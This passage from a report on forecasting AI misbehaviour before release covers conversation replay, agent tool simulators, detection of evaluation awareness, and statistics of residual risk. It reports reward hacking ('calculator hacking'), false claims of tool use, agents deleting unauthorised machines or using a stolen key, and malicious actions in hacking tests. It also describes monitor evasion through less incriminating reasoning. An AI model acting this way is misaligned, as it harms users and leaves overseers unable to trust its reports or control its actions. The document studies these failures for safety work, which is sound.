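A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, but the old rates from GPT-5.2 have one of about 0.87. A selection of these figures, in cases per 100,000 replies, shows where simulation made the forecasts better and where it made them worse.

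| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the old rates, but the data did not support it (p-value 0.66). They scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N replies with the formula −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, which is lower when the forecast made the observed count more probable. Simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common kinds of misbehaviour weigh heavily in this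 average, and simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts, which it forecast poorly, had been excluded.

Simulation had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer cannot use simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

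The simulator's forecasts did better against the challenging prompts, with lower (better) scores in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. They had also improved their simulator after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts they made before the release did not significantly beat those from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

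### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 misbehaved in a new way that OpenAI had not been tracking. It used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

They later ran GPT-5.1 on older conversations and found that their automated audit would have discovered the behaviour before release. This required neither a test written for the behaviour nor an example of it in the old logs, because the new model produced it in response to ordinary requests. Similarly, a stopped school bus was an ordinary situation that became dangerous with Waymo's new software. Replay can therefore reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, if it occurs in situations people already bring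 to the system.

The evidence is a single case, calculator hacking, which was an easy one because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies, but they assume that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 replies. An audit that failed to connect a finance company's letter with a payment could miss far more than ten cases.

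The method did worse once the behaviour was on the list. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, when in fact the rate more than tripled.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Apart from chance, a perfect simulator would reproduce the actual rates in this second run, so any gap comes from the simulated environment. The difference between the second run and the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2, comes from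 the changed mix of conversations. The two errors multiply:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (forecast ÷ second run) × (second run ÷ actual rate)

They can also cancel. If the old conversations halve a rate and the simulator doubles it, the forecast is right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the factor of 2.5 comes from one step between two similar chatbots, and a model with new abilities could change people's conversations much more.

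Rates also change while a model is in use. The typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, which suggests that testers should sample the most recent conversations. But OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

### Can a model recognise a replay?

A replayed conversation contains few of the signs that give a test away. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

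| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

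The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests were mostly homework or users trying out the model. According to a comment under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and other surprises can also raise suspicion of a test in both real and replayed conversations.

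In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In a forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, so the earlier replies may not sound like the new model's own. The table does not show whether a model would detect the difference.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder for agents because their next step depends on the state of files, databases and websites. Testers can rarely rebuild that state exactly, and they can't run an unreleased model on the live systems.

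Williams and colleagues had a language model play the tools, as in ToolEmu, but gave it much more information. They used about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees for which they could recover the full state of the code. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that it could answer an identical command in the same way, including a temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access
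- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

For the invoice agent, the equivalents would be last year's run, the supplier database as it stood that day, old bank receipts and read-only access to the bank account. The judge could also use information that arrived later, such as a finance company's complaint two months after a payment, to decide whether the new agent had paid the right creditor.

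To test how realistic the simulator was, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of its four aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

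A simulator can be almost perfectly realistic on average and still be unrealistic in the runs that matter most. It can rely on the original run only while the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model issues a destructive command that the old one never tried, the simulator may have no recorded reply to copy, just as the recording of the lorry contained no reaction to an unsignalled lane change. A tester would learn more by scoring realism separately for the runs that depart furthest from the original.

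### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since used the method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran the new model and GPT-5.5 in the same simulator so that some of the simulator's flaws would affect both. It predicted that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5, and it found no calculator hacking. The calculator result deserves some caution because the earlier forecast was 21 times too low, although OpenAI changed its simulator before this test.

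Those changes made OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5 no longer comparable with the actual rates, so the company could not fairly carry out the fifth step for that model. A developer could avoid this by keeping the old simulator and judge until it has the results.

Simulation of coding work inside OpenAI suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use provided a rough check on this forecast and found increases of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent could not find them, it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

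OpenAI does not publish such forecasts with every release. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for an August update, relies on other tests. In one, with simulated users, the share of safe replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new one, but experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI says it will investigate the difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as coding agents. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 seriously unwanted actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

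The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, but better behaviour may not explain all of it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, unless Astra often recognised the replay without saying so.

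The monitor is a bigger worry because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, anticipated this problem when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that much better results from a future model could make it more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR argues that outsiders cannot settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

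### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers contributed the conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts made from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

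Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that even these old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But the averages hide some poor forecasts. The errors in 95% of the WildChat forecasts ranged up to a factor of 11 in either direction. Errors were also about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the others. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

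Public data lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which uses invented scenarios to test for more serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may predict how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as overconfidence. In the second case, the agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious failures. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

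### What old logs leave out

Logs record how people used the previous system. If the company starts letting its invoice agent negotiate payment plans in January, no email the agent handled in December will test this. New tools, world events and the time of year also change what people ask for. Users may give a more capable model tasks they would not have trusted to the old one. Testers still have to invent scenarios for anything new.

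Deployment simulation also tests only a single reply. An agent may take many steps within that reply, but the test ends before the user can object, supply missing information or unwittingly make things worse. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But if an agent's mistakes build up over weeks, for example because it works from its own outdated list of payments, each reply may look harmless on its own.

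The sample also has to be large enough to include a failure. OpenAI does not expect its current simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, but it would still happen regularly with enough users.

Purpose-built tests can reach such situations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed the model Astra in simulated hacking exercises that were very difficult and seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the exercise and acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. These runs do not measure how often this would happen at work, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated.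 But a random sample of office coding tasks would contain few or no situations like this one.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more of the risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling in the calculation. This could produce estimates for much rarer failures from the same number of runs. Somebody would still need to know which conversations are risky, which is difficult when a risky one looks routine, as a letter about a sold claim does.

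## Estimating the risk that remains unfound

A system can still be dangerous after testers repair every failure they find, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. One criterion in ISO 21448 is whether the "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour" is sufficiently small (quoted by Birkemeyer and colleagues). Testers cannot count the failures they have not found, but they can sometimes use statistical methods to estimate an upper limit on how often those failures occur.

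### Failure probability per scenario

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring this risk as the probability that a system fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile:

θ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the probability of the scenario in actual use. The formula adds up the probabilities of the scenarios in which the system fails. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so for agents I(x) becomes the share of runs of x that fail.

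If testers divide the operational design domain into categories, the integral becomes a weighted sum, θ = Σ θᵢOpᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure probability within category i and Opᵢ is that category's share of use.

Suppose the invoice agent makes only two mistakes. It pays twice when a supplier sends a reminder (1 invoice in 200), and it pays suppliers that have sold their claims (1 in 20,000). Then θ = 0.005 + 0.00005 = 0.00505. Once the developers have fixed the first mistake, θ falls to 0.00005, which is the residual risk. The testers don't know about the second mistake, so they can't calculate the residual risk and have to estimate it from their test results. The residual risk doesn't include the size of the harm.

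### The rule of three

Suppose testers draw n scenarios independently from the operational profile and the agent passes every one. If the agent's failure probability is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for θ gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n scenarios without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure probability with 95% confidence. An agent with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every scenario.

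If the agent processes 3,000 sampled invoices without a mistake, the testers can claim that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that handles 10,000 invoices a year could still make ten bad payments in that time.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could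 show that automated cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so driving such distances is now feasible. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven before the August 2025 release are poor evidence of how later versions behave around a stopped school bus.

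If a language model causes a disaster once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000). Testers would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they see no disasters in one million conversations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which is thirty times the true rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure in one of every 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

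The rule also requires independent runs. Running 100 emails thirty times each does not count as 3,000 independent runs, because the sample still contains only 100 situations. The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, such as payments to the wrong creditor, more runs will not reveal them.

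Testers often have relevant knowledge beyond their test results. For example, they may have inspected the code that makes the payment tool reject repeated invoice numbers. Zhao and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for combining such knowledge with test results. One of these, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only partial prior knowledge and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. Using prior knowledge can justify a stronger claim from fewer runs, but only if that knowledge is correct.

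### Random or scenario-based tests

A random sample from real use consists mostly of routine cases. Testers who use scenario-based testing instead divide the domain into categories and test each one deliberately. To compare the two approaches, Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model from software engineering. It assumes that the system has a single weakness and that engineers repair it perfectly once a test reveals it. If the weakness causes a failure with probability q in a random scenario, the expected failure probability after t tests is:

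- q(1 − q)ᵗ for random testing
- q ∏(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ for scenario-based testing, where tᵢ is the number of tests in category i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them reveals the weakness

The part after q is the chance that every test misses the weakness.

If a weakness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure in each random test, 10,000 random tests will miss it 37% of the time, whichever category of scenario it belongs to. If scenario-based testers instead divide the same budget into 100 tests for each of 100 listed categories, and sample scenarios within each category in proportion to how often they occur in use, their chance of missing the weakness depends on where it lies.

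| Category that contains the weakness | Chance that one test in it reveals the weakness | Chance that all the tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of use | 1 in 10 | 0.003% |
| 1% of use | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 50% of use | 1 in 5,000 | 98% |
| On nobody's list | No tests | 100% |

Scenario-based testing is far better than random testing for a rare category, which would get only about ten tests in a random sample. It is far worse for a category that makes up half of all use, which would get about 5,000 random tests but only 100 scenario-based ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

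The last row covers the case of the sold claims. If the testers have no category for a change of creditor, they won't test for it, however large their budget. A random sample would still find a weakness of this size 63% of the time, provided that the judge recognised the failure. This is a good reason to use part of the budget for a random sample, even if most of the sample looks dull.

Clean results support a weaker claim when tests are divided among categories than when they are random. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall failure probability. If the same number of tests is divided among categories, a category that makes up half of use might get only 100. Even if all 100 pass, the failure probability within that category could still be 3%, which would contribute 1.5% overall. That is fifty times the bound from random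 testing, and it leaves out any categories missing from the list.

The model assumes perfect repairs, which favours both approaches. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after their repair, and a repaired invoice agent may still make the same mistake when the wording changes. Agents also sometimes pass a test by luck, so a single run is less likely to reveal a weakness.

### When every surprise is rare

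Real systems have many weaknesses, and the risk left after testing depends on how the initial risk was spread among them. Koopman (2018), an automated-vehicle safety specialist, compares two imaginary cars that each have one unsafe surprise per million miles.

Suppose two cars each encounter a surprise once every million miles on average. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, each kind has occurred about ten times, and the engineers may have fixed them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring on average once in 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, the engineers see only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

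Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if driving has a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence from repaired hazards looks good.

Both cars would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so the total doesn't distinguish them. The first car would keep having the same 100 surprises, while nearly every surprise in the second would be new.

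### Types seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate uses this repetition to work out how often something new will appear. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. The formula is very short:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

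Suppose the testers have 200 failing runs of the invoice agent and sort them by cause. If 12 causes appear only once, about 12/200 = 6% of further failures will have a cause nobody has seen. This is because, if each run is set aside in turn, its cause is missing from the other 199 runs in exactly 12 cases. For Koopman's two cars, the same calculation would give about 0% and 99%.

Developers can convert this estimate into a residual risk. If the 200 failures came from 100,000 tasks sampled from real use, failures with new causes should occur in about 12 of every 100,000 further tasks, or 1 in 8,300. This would be the remaining failure rate if the developers fixed every known cause without creating new problems. The rate does not identify the new causes or measure how much harm they would do.

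Driving engineers use a related measure, the rate at which surprises arrive. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking it because, as long as somebody is really looking for surprises, a low rate suggests that the rate will stay low in the near future. The method comes from software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers fix bugs. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong even for a system on which they have usually been accurate.

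Software testers also use Good–Turing before they have found any failure. *STADS* (2018) treats testing like a biologist's search for new species, where each newly reached part of a program counts as one. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug also does something new, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the chance of discovering a new species as an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error.

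The estimate depends heavily on how the testers define the types. If they count letters about sold claims under "other", those letters never register as a new type, and the estimate can fall to zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing to machine learning systems, therefore treats the choice of types as a key step and requires them to capture differences that affect reliability. Types that are too fine cause the opposite problem, because if every email is its own type, every email counts as new.

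The simple formula also assumes that each run belongs to one type. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's first run reaches 23 new parts of the code, so the formula puts the "probability" of finding something new at 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one type seen only once. If five of the invoice agent's 12 rare causes occurred in the same run, only eight runs would count, and the estimate would fall from 6% to 4%. On real programs, Lee and Böhme's method had a fifth of the simple formula's median error.

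### Why a directed search breaks the estimate

Good–Turing estimation requires independent observations from a fixed distribution. A search for failures violates this requirement by design, because it uses each result to choose what to test next.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies programs that generate test inputs and adapt them to the results of earlier inputs. The probability of discovering a given error rises as such a program runs. Estimators that ignore this substantially understate the remaining risk, and a tester who trusted them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

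The pedestrian experiment by Corso and colleagues shows how badly the formula can mislead. All 25 failures from their original search were of the same type, so Good–Turing would predict no new types, but adding a reward for varied failures revealed two more types. The prediction might have been right for the original search, because it had settled on one type, but it would have been useless for judging whether the car could fail in other ways.

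Testers can cause a milder version of the problem even with a random sample if they check the estimate after every batch and stop as soon as it looks low enough, because they are likely to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Earlier uses of Good–Turing for AI fixed the number of tests in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator that remains valid whenever testers decide to stop, but the sample still has to represent real use.

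### Making failures more common on purpose

Oversampling risky situations and correcting for it in the calculation, as Williams and colleagues suggest, is called importance sampling.

Suppose emails about a change of creditor make up 0.1% of the invoice agent's mail, and the testers draw half of their 1,000 tests from this group. Such emails are then 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so each failure among them counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the agent fails 50 of these 500 tests and none of the other 500, the estimated failure rate is (50 ÷ 500) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A plain random sample of 1,000 emails would have contained about one such email and probably no failure.

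Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's replies. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity, which makes harmful replies more common. They then sample k replies from it and calculate:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge rates reply xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would give that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe version would.

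Angell and colleagues showed that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. Importance sampling matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

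The estimates were specific to the exact wording, so a precise estimate for one prompt can be almost useless for another. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would comply rose from about 1 in a million to 19%.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Their formula for longer conversations needs a simulated user and multiplies the ratio p/q over all the turns. Over an agent's many steps, these products could differ so much between runs that a few runs would determine the estimate.

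Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the second model. Their method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies some of the suspicious ones and drops some of the harmless-looking ones, adjusting their weights so that the total probability of each group stays the same. For example, if 10 of 100 unfinished replies look suspicious, the method might continue with 50 suspicious ones weighted 0.002 each and 50 harmless-looking ones weighted 0.018 each. The estimate is correct on average even if the sorting is poor, but it is less precise. Researchers can also use the same replies to get an unbiased estimate for a different behaviour they choose later.

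An estimator that is right on average can still produce a single estimate that is far off. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compared estimates from several methods against known probabilities. Some estimates collapsed to zero, and a developer who saw only that result could not tell whether the system was safe. Another problem was overestimation, which for one method was most severe for the rarest events.

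Importance sampling also works only if everything that can happen in real use has some chance of appearing in the tests. In the mailbox example, the other 500 tests came from ordinary mail, so an unlisted failure could still appear there and would count about double. If the testers had dropped the ordinary mail to save time, the estimate would have left out such failures with no sign that anything was missing.

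### Extrapolating from near misses

Researchers can also forecast rare failures without causing any. Two inputs can both have produced only harmless replies even though one is much more likely to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with the elicitation probability p, the probability that a given input produces the behaviour being forecast.

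Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score increases, at least among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the much larger number of inputs expected in real use.

Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 inputs typically produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 inputs and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test of 1,000 inputs would probably never have shown the behaviour, but the riskiest of 100,000 should produce it one time in ten.

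Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

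Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how many would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. They acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do as an agent. They also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source.

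A later test was less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will be riskiest in real use. To see what happens when the second assumption fails, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Without them in the test set, the line described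 only the ordinary prompts. A better forecasting method might not help, because a model's behaviour on common inputs may reveal little about how it behaves on a rare kind.

As a remedy, they fine-tuned the model to make its riskiest responses easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60 and made the model safer. However, the training needs examples of the rare kind of failure, and they tested the result only on the kinds of task used in training. The method can therefore make known kinds of failure more predictable, but there is no evidence that it does so for kinds missing from the training data.

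Angell and colleagues extrapolated more successfully, using their own estimates of p, but their problem was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 rephrased requests into a test set and a deployment set. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every original would have had rewordings in both sets. The result is therefore good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but almost no evidence about new kinds of request.

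### Which estimates include unlisted kinds

The methods differ in whether a failure that nobody has listed can affect the result.

| Method | Can it account for an unlisted kind of failure? |
|---|---|
| Rule of three | Yes, if the runs are a random sample of real use and the judge recognises the failure |
| Good–Turing | Yes, under the same conditions, if the failure would count as a new type |
| Scenario-based tests | Not if the situation belongs to no listed category |
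| Importance sampling | Only if the judge can recognise the failure and the altered sample can still produce it |
| Extrapolation from near misses | No, because somebody must name the behaviour before measuring how close each input comes to it |

Importance sampling and extrapolation can still account for an unexpected trigger if the behaviour it causes has been named. Suppose the testers define the behaviour as "pays somebody who is not owed the money". A court order that redirects a debt can then raise the estimate even if nobody thought of court orders, provided the test inputs include such orders, as a random sample of old emails might.

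Every method in the table depends on the judge, and testers can apply the rule of three to the judge too. Suppose the judge passes all 3,000 randomly sampled runs of the invoice agent, and the accounts clerk reads a random 300 of them. If she finds no mistakes, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of passed runs containing a failure that she would recognise and the judge missed. This is ten times the 0.1% bound that the judge's results seemed to support. She would have to read all 3,000 runs and find no mistakes to support a 0.1% bound on these failures.

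## When simulation evidence supports a deployment claim

A deployment claim is a statement about how a system will behave in real use, made to justify releasing it. "The company can let the invoice agent pay its bills" is a deployment claim. "The invoice agent passed its tests" only describes what happened in a simulator, so testers need an argument to get from that result to the deployment claim. The more they want to claim, the stronger that argument has to be.

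### Four claims

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen. | The agent can pay a supplier that has sold its claim. | One run, and a reason to think the same events could occur outside the simulator |
| This version is worse than that one. | The new model makes more double payments than the old one. | Repeated runs of both versions on the same scenarios, weighted by how often each situation occurs |
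| Failures will occur at about this rate. | The agent will make about one bad payment per 10,000 invoices. | A sample that follows the operational profile, and evidence that simulated rates match real ones |
| No unreasonable risk remains. | The company can let the agent pay its bills. | Rates for every serious kind of failure, and an allowance for kinds that nobody has found |

The first claim needs little evidence because it is only about what is possible. The testers can show the run to the accounts clerk and ask whether a finance company might send such a letter, and whether the real payment tool would have accepted the payment. If she says yes to both, the failure is real, even if the rest of the test suite was unrepresentative. Testers can use this kind of claim to stop a release, but not to justify one.

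Comparing two versions of an agent is often easier than measuring either one, because a flaw in the simulator tends to affect both. But the mix of scenarios can reverse the result. Suppose half of the tests are reminders and half are corrected invoices. The old version mishandles 2% of the reminders and 10% of the corrected invoices, an average of 6%. The new version mishandles 6% of the reminders and 2% of the corrected invoices, an average of 4%, so it looks better. If reminders are nine times as common as corrected invoices in the company's real mail, the old version mishandles 2.8% of these emails and the new one 5.6%.

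A comparison is also misleading if simulation affects the versions differently. For example, a new model that recognises tests more often than the old one may appear safer in simulation even if it is no safer in deployment.

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT show how much harder the third claim is to support than the second. They usually predicted the direction of a large change correctly, but one predicted rate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on their current method.

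No test can determine how much risk is acceptable, so the fourth claim also requires someone to set a limit, preferably before seeing the results. One bad payment in 10,000 may be fine if the supplier returns the money, but unacceptable if the mistake can bankrupt the company.

### Six premises

An argument from simulated results to a rate in real use has six premises:

1. The scenarios resemble real use.
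2. The simulated environment responds as the real one would.
3. The agent behaves as it would if nobody were testing it.
4. The judge notices harm when it occurs.
5. The sample is large enough.
6. Use does not change after release.

A claim that a failure can happen requires only that the situation is possible, the tools responded plausibly, and the judge was right about one run. A claim about how often it happens requires all six premises, and errors in them can multiply. Suppose the judge finds a failure in 1 of every 10,000 simulated runs. If the tests halved the failure rate by including too few difficult emails, the judge missed half of the failures, and the agent failed a third as often because it was more careful during tests, the real rate is 12 in 10,000.

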